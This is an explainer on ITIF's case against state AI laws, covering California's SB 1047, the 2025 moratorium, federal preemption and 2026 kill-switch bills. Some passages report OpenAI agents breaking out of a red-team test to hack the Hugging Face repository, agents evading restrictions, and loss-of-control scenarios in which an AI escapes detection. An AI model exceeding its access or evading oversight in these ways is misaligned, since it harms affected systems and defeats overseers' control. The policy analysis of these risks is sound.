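# ITIF on State AI Laws: California's SB 1047, the 2025 Moratorium and Federal Preemption

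## ITIF, its view of AI risk, and what federal preemption means

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on technology policy. It opposes state laws that govern how companies build artificial intelligence, and it wants Congress to override them. It made this argument against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risk, and again in 2025, when Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. ITIF takes this position because it thinks there is too little evidence for the gravest fears about AI to justify legislation, and that fifty legislatures should not each write rules for a national industry.

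### The organization and its funding

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and led it for two decades. Daniel Castro, who joined in 2007, succeeded him as president on May 4, 2026, according to ITIF (2026). Castro also founded the Center for Data Innovation, the part of ITIF that publishes most of its work on AI law, and ITIF's *Daniel Castro* page still lists him as the Center's director. Hodan Omaar, who wrote its critiques of the California and New York AI safety laws, has left, and ITIF's *Hodan Omaar* page describes her as a former senior policy manager. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who has been on the other side of the debate over state power, joined the Center as associate director of AI policy in June 2026, after three terms in the Virginia House of Delegates. She had also been vice chair of the National Conference of State Legislatures' task force on AI, according to ITIF (2026).

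ITIF openly describes innovation as "almost always a force for good" and says policy should nearly always err on the side of encouraging it. Unlike libertarians, it favors public investment and industrial strategy. It also accepts regulation that meets a reasonable public purpose while hindering innovation as little as possible.

Most of ITIF's money comes from donations. Tax data in Civic Intelligence's *Information Technology and Innovation* profile show revenue of $5.8 million for the year to February 2025, including $5.25 million in contributions, and spending of $6.9 million. ITIF's *Our Supporters* page lists donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX. It does not name OpenAI. Many other donors on the list, such as Pfizer, Norfolk Southern and Walt Disney, are not mainly AI businesses, and one is listed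 as "Anonymous." The page does not give amounts, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the money comes from companies that state AI laws would bind.

ITIF paid $132,000 that year to the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade association, for human resources services and shared space. The Council's president, Jason Oxman, is listed as ITIF's treasurer. The same filing, as Civic Intelligence reproduces it, lists 23 of the 24 voting board members as independent, a term that on this form mainly concerns a member's own financial dealings with the organization. ITIF reported no lobbying.

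Critics have long linked ITIF's positions to its industry funding. In 2017 the news site Gizmodo mocked ITIF for complaining about negative coverage of technology while taking the industry's money, and Media Bias/Fact Check's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF)* entry notes that some critics regard it as aligned with large technology companies. In October 2025 ITIF (2025) defended Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, all of which are on its donor list, and called the prevailing criticism of them superficial. ITIF addresses its funding in general terms, saying it follows an internal code of ethics that includes editorial independence.

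ITIF's ties to its donors are a good reason to check its claims about compliance costs against other evidence. They do not show that donors dictate its conclusions, and its position on AI risk is evidence against the simplest version of that charge. Anthropic is a donor, yet Castro has publicly disputed warnings from Anthropic's researchers and opposed the slowdown that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for.

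### How preemption works

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law, which lawyers call preemption. Nutrition labels are one example. In the late 1980s, many states were considering their own labeling bills. Food manufacturers sold nationally and feared having to meet different requirements in each state, so they lobbied Congress to step in. Congress wrote tough national rules that states could enforce but not change (Fu and Phillips-Robins, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, 2025).

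Preemption is express when a federal statute explicitly bars states from doing something. It is implied when the statute has no such provision but a court infers that it displaces state law. If a state required a figure on the cereal box that federal rules prohibited, no manufacturer could obey both, so the state rule would be preempted. A court may also conclude that Congress meant to occupy the whole field of labeling, which would displace even state rules that don't conflict with federal ones. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, note in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) that courts traditionally presume Congress did not intend to displace the states' historic powers over health and safety unless it made that purpose clear. Vague preemption language may therefore achieve less than its sponsors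 hope, although lawyers dispute how far the presumption applies to express clauses.

How much states can regulate depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which lets them be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. A federal law that required every label to list sugar but let states require caffeine as well would be a floor. When Congress sets a ceiling, the federal standard may also be weak. After Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred such state requirements and substituted what Fu and Phillips-Robins call "a far weaker federal standard."

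A moratorium, by contrast, stops states from enforcing certain laws for a fixed period, whether or not federal rules replace them. It is as if Congress had suspended state food labels for ten years without designing a national label. The 2025 proposal would have done this to most state laws aimed specifically at AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins object that Congress has typically supplied a replacement when it preempts state laws. They also cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it creates a federal scheme regulating the private parties involved. Frazier and Thierer answer the historical point by citing the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped discriminatory state taxes on electronic commerce without creating a new federal regime.

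Generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud or discrimination, apply whether or not AI is involved, and they would mostly survive a moratorium. For example, a lender that used software to discriminate would still be violating anti-discrimination law.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

The most contested state bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, legislators usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, through a vast number of calculations, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a legal cut-off in that count, most often 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or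 word fragment, of training text. A model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after roughly 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is about 10^26. The threshold's main advantage is that developers can do this calculation before training starts. Its weakness is that compute is only a proxy. Better methods let later models do more with less training, and the count doesn't show how a model will be used.

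A law built on such a threshold puts duties on the developer, possibly before the model has any customers. ITIF would keep states out of this area, letting them regulate how people use AI within their borders but not how companies build it. Others without ITIF's general outlook draw a similar line. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who considered sweeping preemption unnecessary in 2025, still thought the case for federal rules was strongest in model development, a national business with high fixed costs. They thought states had traditional advantages in regulating mortgage screening and self-driving cars. Google, whose parent company funds ITIF, makes a comparable distinction. Its president of global affairs, Walker (2026), proposes a federally overseen, industry-backed body to set safety standards for frontier models, and would adapt existing laws for everyday applications.

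### Demonstrated harms and the extinction argument

ITIF disagrees with many advocates of AI safety laws about what justifies legislation. It holds that law should target demonstrated harms and leave the underlying technology alone. According to a summary on ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* page, a few concerns about AI need regulation that addresses AI specifically, but most do not.

ITIF held this view before the state bills. Omaar (2023) opened her statement to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" with a section on fears about "god-like AI." In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) dismissed proposals for a ban as speculation and preferred incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems.

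Castro treated the subject more fully in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, which the Center for Data Innovation published on September 16, 2026. Castro was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that the people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with the warning and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Outside Anthropic, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

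Castro asks where the 10 percent comes from, and his answer is that it has no empirical basis. No AI system has ever become an autonomous, self-improving agent bent on eliminating people. There is no historical record from which to calculate a frequency, and no tested model that converts today's capabilities into a probability of extinction. The scenario also needs a series of things to go wrong:

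1. An AI system becomes vastly more capable.
2. It acquires or develops objectives that conflict with human interests.
3. It gains sufficient autonomy and access to resources.
4. People fail to detect or contain its behavior.
5. It overcomes the technical, institutional and physical constraints that remain.

Castro acknowledges that researchers have demonstrated parts of this in controlled settings, but he finds little evidence that the whole sequence will happen in the real world.

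He is right that Hubinger's figure is a judgment, not a measurement. But the number of steps alone does not determine how likely the outcome is. The probability of the whole chain is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Five steps at 63 percent each come to about 10 percent, which is Hubinger's number, while five at 30 percent come to about one in 400. The steps are also linked, because a system capable enough for the first would presumably be better at obtaining resources and avoiding detection. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, cautions against multiplying guesses for this reason. The essay rejects the idea that extinction within four years is established science, but also the idea that analysis is impossible without a historical frequency. Researchers can still study mechanisms, test components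 and ask experts for their judgment.

Other experts share Hubinger's concern, for what their judgment is worth. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

Castro also compares the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the planet. The comparison is poor. Physicists could dismiss that fear because cosmic rays had struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, but nobody has a similar record for machines more capable than people.

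The strongest reply to Castro is that a legislature that waits for an observed frequency of extinction cannot act in time, because extinction would happen only once and leave nobody to compile the statistics. This reply does not depend on any particular percentage. When the potential loss is this large and irreversible, even a modest reduction in a poorly known risk may be very valuable. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates that cutting the probability by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers claims no expertise and does not know how worried to be, and this uncertainty is part of the case for taking the question seriously.

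Expected-value reasoning of this kind can justify too much, since almost any invented probability looks decisive when multiplied by eight billion. It also leaves out the downsides of precaution. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), a response to a federal bill against superintelligent AI, Castro counts medical breakthroughs among the benefits at stake and argues that China would carry on regardless. But a ban sacrifices more than any other form of precaution. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock propose avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act, and they deny that safer development is necessarily slower.

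Castro accepts more of this than his headline argument suggests. He writes that uncertainty about catastrophe justifies research into dangerous capabilities, containment and alignment. He counts fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation as real risks, along with AI agents that find ways around restrictions or take actions their developers did not foresee. He wants serious investment in security, testing, monitoring and accountability. In May, ITIF (2026) quoted him as saying, "The cyber threat is real." His remedy was for American companies to defend themselves with AI, without new controls on AI systems.

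The remaining disagreement is over binding rules, and it depends largely on what "demonstrated" means. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, concedes that catastrophic impacts are still theoretical but says that the capabilities, especially in cyber, are not. He wants mandatory vetting of frontier models before release, as the United States already requires for other products that affect health and safety. Regulators require toxicity tests for a drug before it has harmed anyone. If a demonstrated capability is enough to justify a rule, much of the risk that Castro himself describes already qualifies.

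His account of the evidence was also too narrow when he published it. He wrote that unexpected behavior by AI agents had occurred in "controlled environments." But two months earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its models went out of control and hacked into a major code repository, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. That incident was far less serious than extinction, but it happened outside the laboratory.

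Accepting the case for precaution would not settle which government should act. A person can want mandatory testing of frontier models and think that only Congress should require it. Castro's doubts about the evidence, if sound, count against a federal mandate as much as a Californian one. ITIF's objections to state AI laws draw on both arguments, one about the evidence and the other about which government should act. SB 1047, a state bill about catastrophic harm from frontier models, was open to both.

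## California's SB 1047: ITIF's objections and the bill that was vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill dealt with catastrophes: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million or more in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or similar damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. It would have required developers of frontier models to address these dangers before they started training. Hodan Omaar responded the same month in ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. Wiener then rewrote much of the bill, and some of Omaar's objections that were good in February no longer applied by August. The legislature passed the bill late that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September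 29.

### The February bill

Omaar first asked which models the bill covered. As introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to models expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It also covered a model that fell below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but had "similar general capability." Omaar called this last clause largely unintelligible because the bill did not define its terms. She was right, since a developer could not check a model against a threshold and a benchmark that the bill did not name.

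She next criticized self-certification. The bill required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination," meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A developer could qualify by showing that the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already considered safe. It then had to certify the basis for its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

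Omaar objected that developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists, and she quoted a leading academic paper on frontier regulation to that effect. But the bill did not require developers to predict. A developer that was unsure could train the model under extra precautions, test it once it was finished and certify it then, an option Omaar did not mention.

She also wrote that if other people misused a model in ways its developer could not foresee, the new agency "could seemingly hold them liable for a felony." This was a misreading, because the Division could advise the attorney general about violations but could not prosecute anyone, and the attorney general's lawsuits under the bill were civil. Perjury also requires a deliberate lie. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) makes this point against later critics who claimed that developers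 could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, and quotes Wiener's reply that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." It also acknowledges a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause. Kohler and Klaus (2024), who were broadly sympathetic to the bill, called the perjury penalties "arguably extraneous" in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*.

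A developer that did not certify before training had to meet nine requirements, which Omaar called "entirely impractical." Several were paperwork, such as reviewing the safety protocol each year and sending the Division any changes within 10 business days. Others were demanding but familiar. The developer had to protect the model against sophisticated hackers, write down a testing procedure, put senior staff in charge, and hold off on training while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. Supporters argued that most developers had already voluntarily promised testing and safety planning at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

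The third requirement deserved Omaar's description. Developers had to "implement all covered guidance," which included:

- guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from the new Division;
- applicable safety standards from any standards-setting organization;
- industry best practices, including practices "commonly or generally recognized" by academic or nonprofit experts.

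Experts disagree, and a developer could not have implemented two contradictory recommendations. This was Omaar's best objection.

She also objected to the second requirement, a capability to shut the model down promptly, "including all copies and derivatives." The introduced text limited this to machines within the "custody, control, or possession of a person," but did not say which person. The duty was manageable if this meant the developer, but if it meant anybody, no developer could publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) and still comply, because strangers would be running copies on their own computers. Brookings says the early versions unambiguously required the developer's control, but the introduced text was less clear than that.

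The bill would also have regulated data centers with computing clusters that had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and internet addresses, ask about its business purpose, and keep the records for seven years. The operator would also have needed its own emergency shutdown capability. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, so ordinary web hosting was far below the threshold.

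### What changed by August

Wiener amended the bill several times, most heavily in mid-August. The table compares the provisions Omaar criticized with the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Omaar's target in February | The bill as passed in August |
|---|---|
| Models of "similar general capability" | No such clause. A model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute |
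| Certification before training, under penalty of perjury | No certification before training. An annual compliance statement to the attorney general, with civil liability for lying |
| Frontier Model Division | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, inside a different state agency |
| Duty to "implement all covered guidance" | Duty to "consider" best practices and guidance |
| Shutdown of all copies and derivatives | Shutdown of models and derivatives that the developer controls |
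| Monitoring and shutdown duties for data centers | Much the same duties |

Not all of these changes helped developers. In June a California State Assembly committee analysis proposed eliminating the certification route, by then called the "limited duty exemption." Removing it addressed Omaar's complaint about certification, but it meant that under the final bill developers of covered models could not avoid the safety duties by showing in advance that their models were harmless. The final bill also required annual independent audits from 2026 and publication of a redacted safety protocol, neither of which was in the February text.

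The cost test addressed a separate concern, that cheaper computing would eventually bring startups and universities over the 10^26 compute threshold. From 2027, a state agency could have changed that threshold, but the $100 million cost threshold would have changed only with inflation. Someone who modified an existing covered model would have become responsible for it only after spending more than $10 million on additional training.

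The standard of care also changed. The February bill required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability and to have a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance." The final bill required "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks, a standard courts have applied for centuries. Kohler and Klaus point out that AI developers already owe reasonable care under the common law of torts, so the bill would mostly have spelled out what that duty involved. It would also have let the state act against a company that refused to test, whereas existing tort law mostly leaves developers to make their own judgments and face lawsuits afterward.

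The bill is less clear than some supporters suggested about how early the state could act. Brookings says that, after a change requested by the AI company Anthropic, the attorney general could sue only when a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The final text attaches a similar condition to civil penalties against developers. Those penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. But the same list of remedies includes injunctions without that condition, so a court might have ordered a negligent developer to fix its procedures before anything went wrong.

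The amendments left the data-center rules almost intact and did not resolve the larger objection that a state should not regulate how companies build models. R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a letter from eight business and policy groups, acknowledged that supporters had adopted amendments in good faith but argued that the bill still regulated "model development instead of misuse." It also complained that nobody could determine the "average market price" of cloud computing because of negotiated discounts. This objection was weak, because the bill let developers make their own reasonable assessment.

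ITIF did not sign the letter, and it does not appear to have published its own analysis of the amended bill. Its statement after the veto refers to "extensive compliance burdens" and directs readers to an article by the Center for Data Innovation, but does not mention the amendments. Omaar's most concrete criticisms were of wording that Wiener had since removed. ITIF could still have opposed the final bill on principle, or argued that audits and data-center monitoring were too expensive, but it made neither argument against the text that reached the governor.

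Omaar's prediction that companies would leave California was more a political argument than an objection to the bill's drafting. OpenAI made the same prediction in August, and Wiener called it a "tired argument," Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. The bill's final definition of a developer depended on who trained the model, not where, so a company that moved to Texas would still have had to comply unless it also gave up the California market. Some companies might have left anyway, since executives sometimes move because of the general business climate. But Omaar did not estimate how many would go, and the veto prevented any test of the prediction.

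### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's design but accepted that there was a problem to solve. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols with enforceable consequences.

Newsom had two main objections to SB 1047. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models might create "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that a large system would face the same "stringent standards" whether it was making critical decisions or doing something basic. He wanted a framework based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

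Newsom's first complaint is in tension with ITIF's. The February bill covered models based on their computing power, but it also covered models of similar capability. Omaar criticized the vaguest part of that language, Wiener dropped the capability tests, and Newsom then faulted the bill for regulating models based only on size. A clearer capability test might have satisfied both Omaar and Newsom, although any test of general ability could have missed a small model specialized in biology.

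The blogger thezvi answered the second complaint in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, writing that the bill did not restrict functions at all. Under the bill, the question was whether a model was safe to release, and after that the developer was "in the clear." That is an overstatement, because audits and incident reports would have continued for as long as the model was in use, but the basic reply is right. A general-purpose model that can write a shopping list may also be able to help someone attack a power grid, and a developer releasing it cannot know what users will ask it to do. Regulating only high-risk uses would miss people who don't disclose that their use is high-risk.

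ITIF welcomed the veto but did not share all of Governor Newsom's reasoning. Daniel Castro, then an ITIF vice president, called it "the right decision for California's digital economy." Like Newsom, he thought the bill lacked a basis in evidence, and he praised the governor's narrower laws on deepfakes. But he called "misguided" Newsom's statement that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. Castro said that no single state should set the rules for the AI economy and that Congress should promptly preempt future state legislation.

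Wiener could have met Newsom's objections by writing a better bill, but not ITIF's, because ITIF wanted a federal law instead of a state one. Castro warned that California "may not show the same restraint next time." A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law on frontier models.

### The federal alternative

Omaar proposed national standards that would preempt state ones, and she said Wiener was wrong to think federal action unlikely. She cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023, under which the Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute was gathering advice on safety standards, and she thought California would only "duplicate and convolute" that work. Newsom's veto message also cited the institute's forthcoming guidance.

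President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission centered on national security and American competitiveness. The center continued some of the technical work, testing models under voluntary agreements with developers, but the assurance that federal safety policy made a state law unnecessary no longer held.

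Omaar could not have known who would win the 2024 election, but she could have known that a new president might take office within a year and could quickly revoke an executive order. The order also fell short of the binding national standard she preferred, which only Congress could have supplied. It required developers to report very large training runs and share safety-test results, but the institute's guidance was voluntary and so did not preempt state law. As Kohler and Klaus noted just after the veto, no law required companies to test their models before release. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a binding standard for frontier models, so Wiener was right, at least, that federal legislation was not coming soon.

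The final bill also partly addressed the charge of duplication. State guidance and audit rules had to be consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from NIST and the institute. Another clause exempted work under federal contracts where the requirements strictly conflicted. According to Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Wiener said he would welcome strong federal legislation that preempted SB 1047, but he would not hold back a state law while waiting for it.

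### Kill switches return in 2026

The idea of a shutdown requirement came up again after SB 1047 was vetoed. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked into the code repository Hugging Face in July 2026, politicians of both parties began proposing kill switches. David Kertai responded that September in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem*.

The most developed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced on July 23. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down," according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems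 that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

Kertai also cites the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and says it "failed" in the Senate. The bill never got a vote on its merits. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, and Rand Paul refused (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). The third proposal is an executive order in which Newsom asked his administration for further safety recommendations, including a kill switch for frontier models. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that included a kill switch, but his veto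 message did not object to that part.

Kertai accepts that an emergency shutdown could sometimes be useful. His argument is that a government mandate would add risks and solve little:

- Hackers would target the shutdown mechanism, and someone might forge a government order.
- Operators often need a more precise tool, such as revoking an agent's credentials or cutting off its network access.
- The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, may have no means of stopping other people's copies.
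- Shutting down a model does not repair systems it has already broken into.

The last point is correct, and the Hugging Face incident supports it. OpenAI still had to revoke credentials and rebuild compromised infrastructure. It also did not publicly connect the attack to its own systems until four days after the agents got in, and an official cannot order the shutdown of a system nobody has identified. But an emergency stop can limit damage even if it cannot repair it. These are reasons to require other controls as well, and Kertai does not show that they make an emergency stop worthless.

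Kertai's security argument is weaker against the Lieu-Moran bill than it first appears. The bill requires companies to be able to stop their own systems, and he says developers and operators can already intervene on theirs. If so, the mandate would give hackers little new to attack. Forged orders are a concern, but a company can check an order before obeying it.

Kertai also worries that foreign customers will stop trusting American AI if the US government can switch it off. He cites the Commerce Department forcing Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department did this without a kill-switch law, so rejecting the bill would not remove that power. A law specifying when officials could order a shutdown might reassure customers, but the current proposals leave much of this open. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) warns that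 it remains unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

A more serious gap in the Lieu-Moran bill is that it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The bill applies to systems offered to third parties, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," meaning tests in which people deliberately provoke bad behavior. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

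SB 1047 was better designed in this respect. It required developers to have a shutdown capability before training began, so the duty would have covered unreleased models under test. It also left the first decision on a shutdown to the developer, who had to write down the conditions for one in advance. The attorney general could seek a court injunction, but no state official could order a shutdown directly. Kertai's warnings about government shutdown orders are therefore a weak objection to the 2024 bill. The bill's final text had also already addressed the open-weight problem by limiting the duty to models the developer controlled.

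## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and ITIF's case for preemption

On May 22, 2025, eight months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium, which ITIF supported, covered far more than frontier models. When the Senate removed it from the bill on July 1, Daniel Castro asked Congress to try again. He argued for preemption again in November, when Republicans were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill.

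### The House text

The moratorium was part of *H.R. 1*, the U.S. House of Representatives' tax and spending package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. One section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace its old computer systems with commercial AI. The same section barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce."

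The definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to include any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. A credit score fits that description. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) thought the moratorium might also void New York's limits on addictive social media feeds for children.

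States could still have enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty. They could also have enforced a law that met three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permitting in ways that helped people adopt it.
- It imposed no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation or civil liability, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
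- Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

Frazier and Thierer read these as separate exceptions, so an ordinary consumer protection law would have needed to meet only the second. But the House text joined the two conditions with "and." Under a literal reading, a fraud statute would have failed the first condition because its purpose is not to promote AI. A court would probably have let the statute stand by holding that a law against fraud does not regulate AI, but companies could have argued otherwise.

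Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who has since joined ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, sponsored a 2025 Virginia law that makes it a crime to use deepfakes for fraud or defamation and lets the people depicted sue. Because the House text made an exception for criminal penalties, Virginia could have kept prosecuting offenders, but victims might have lost their right to sue.

### The Senate and the 99–1 vote

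The House passed the bill 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass fiscal legislation with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The Senate's Byrd rule bars reconciliation bills from including provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a plain ban on state AI laws was open to challenge.

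On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Cruz first proposed barring states that regulated AI from a $42 billion fund. A later version applied only to a new $500 million fund, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The Senate parliamentarian let the provision stay in the bill. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the Commerce secretary could still use the $42 billion fund as leverage, for example by reclaiming unspent money and attaching the new condition to it.

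Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. States could keep laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and likeness rights, among others, provided those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that AI companies would bear almost all of the ELVIS Act's burden, so the condition probably canceled the protection Blackburn had negotiated. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejected that reading, but at best Tennessee would have had to convince a court that the act met the condition.

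Blackburn abandoned the deal the next night. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the provision. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, as Communications Daily reported in *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025), so the tally overstates how many senators rejected preemption in principle.

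### ITIF's response

ITIF's distinctive contribution to the debate was an argument about federal IT. On May 30, Castro (2025), in *Fragmented AI Laws Will Slow Federal IT Modernization in the US*, linked the moratorium to the $500 million in the same section of the bill. Agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs buy off-the-shelf commercial software. In ITIF's summary of the argument, inconsistent state laws would distort the market for that software, reduce its scale and leave agencies with worse products.

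The connection between state AI laws and federal modernization is weak. A state law that led a vendor to abandon a product would hurt federal buyers, but a law requiring Illinois employers to notify job applicants would hardly affect Veterans Affairs. The $500 million was also only for the Commerce Department. The argument was more useful procedurally, because supporters were citing the modernization money as a reason to treat the moratorium as a budget measure.

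On July 1 Castro called the Senate vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI," according to ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025). He said a moratorium would have given Congress space to write a single national framework, and urged Congress to revisit it "as a standalone measure." A standalone bill would have needed 60 Senate votes, including at least seven from Democrats.

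### Castro's case for preemption

Castro made the general case for preemption in two articles. In May, *Congress Should Preempt Onslaught of State AI Laws* described companies struggling to navigate conflicting mandates. *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, published in November, answered 15 objections.

He begins with the Constitution, arguing that AI services are interstate commerce, which Congress has the power to regulate, because companies deliver them over the internet. This argument is fairly strong for frontier models. Even Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, a critique of the moratorium, says the federal government would ideally be their main regulator. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* argues that the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution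 does not give the federal government. Even if Congress has the power to act, it still has to decide how much state authority to preempt.

Bullock's best example is electricity. Americans began using it at home in the 1880s, but Congress did not take over regulation of interstate wholesale sales until 1935. It left retail sales to the states, which still license electricians. Nobody could have sensibly divided those responsibilities in 1890. Bullock thinks Congress should likewise preempt narrow categories of AI law as it comes to understand them.

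Supporters of state power also describe the states as laboratories of democracy that can try different rules and learn from the results. Castro accepts this argument for schools and housing, but not when the experiment forces every nationally distributed model to meet 50 conflicting design rules. His reply is good where a rule affects how a developer trains a model, because training a separate model for each state would be far too expensive. It is weaker where a company can adjust a product for one state. Washington, for example, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond when users express thoughts of self-harm. A company could follow that rule only for Washington users, or choose to follow it everywhere.

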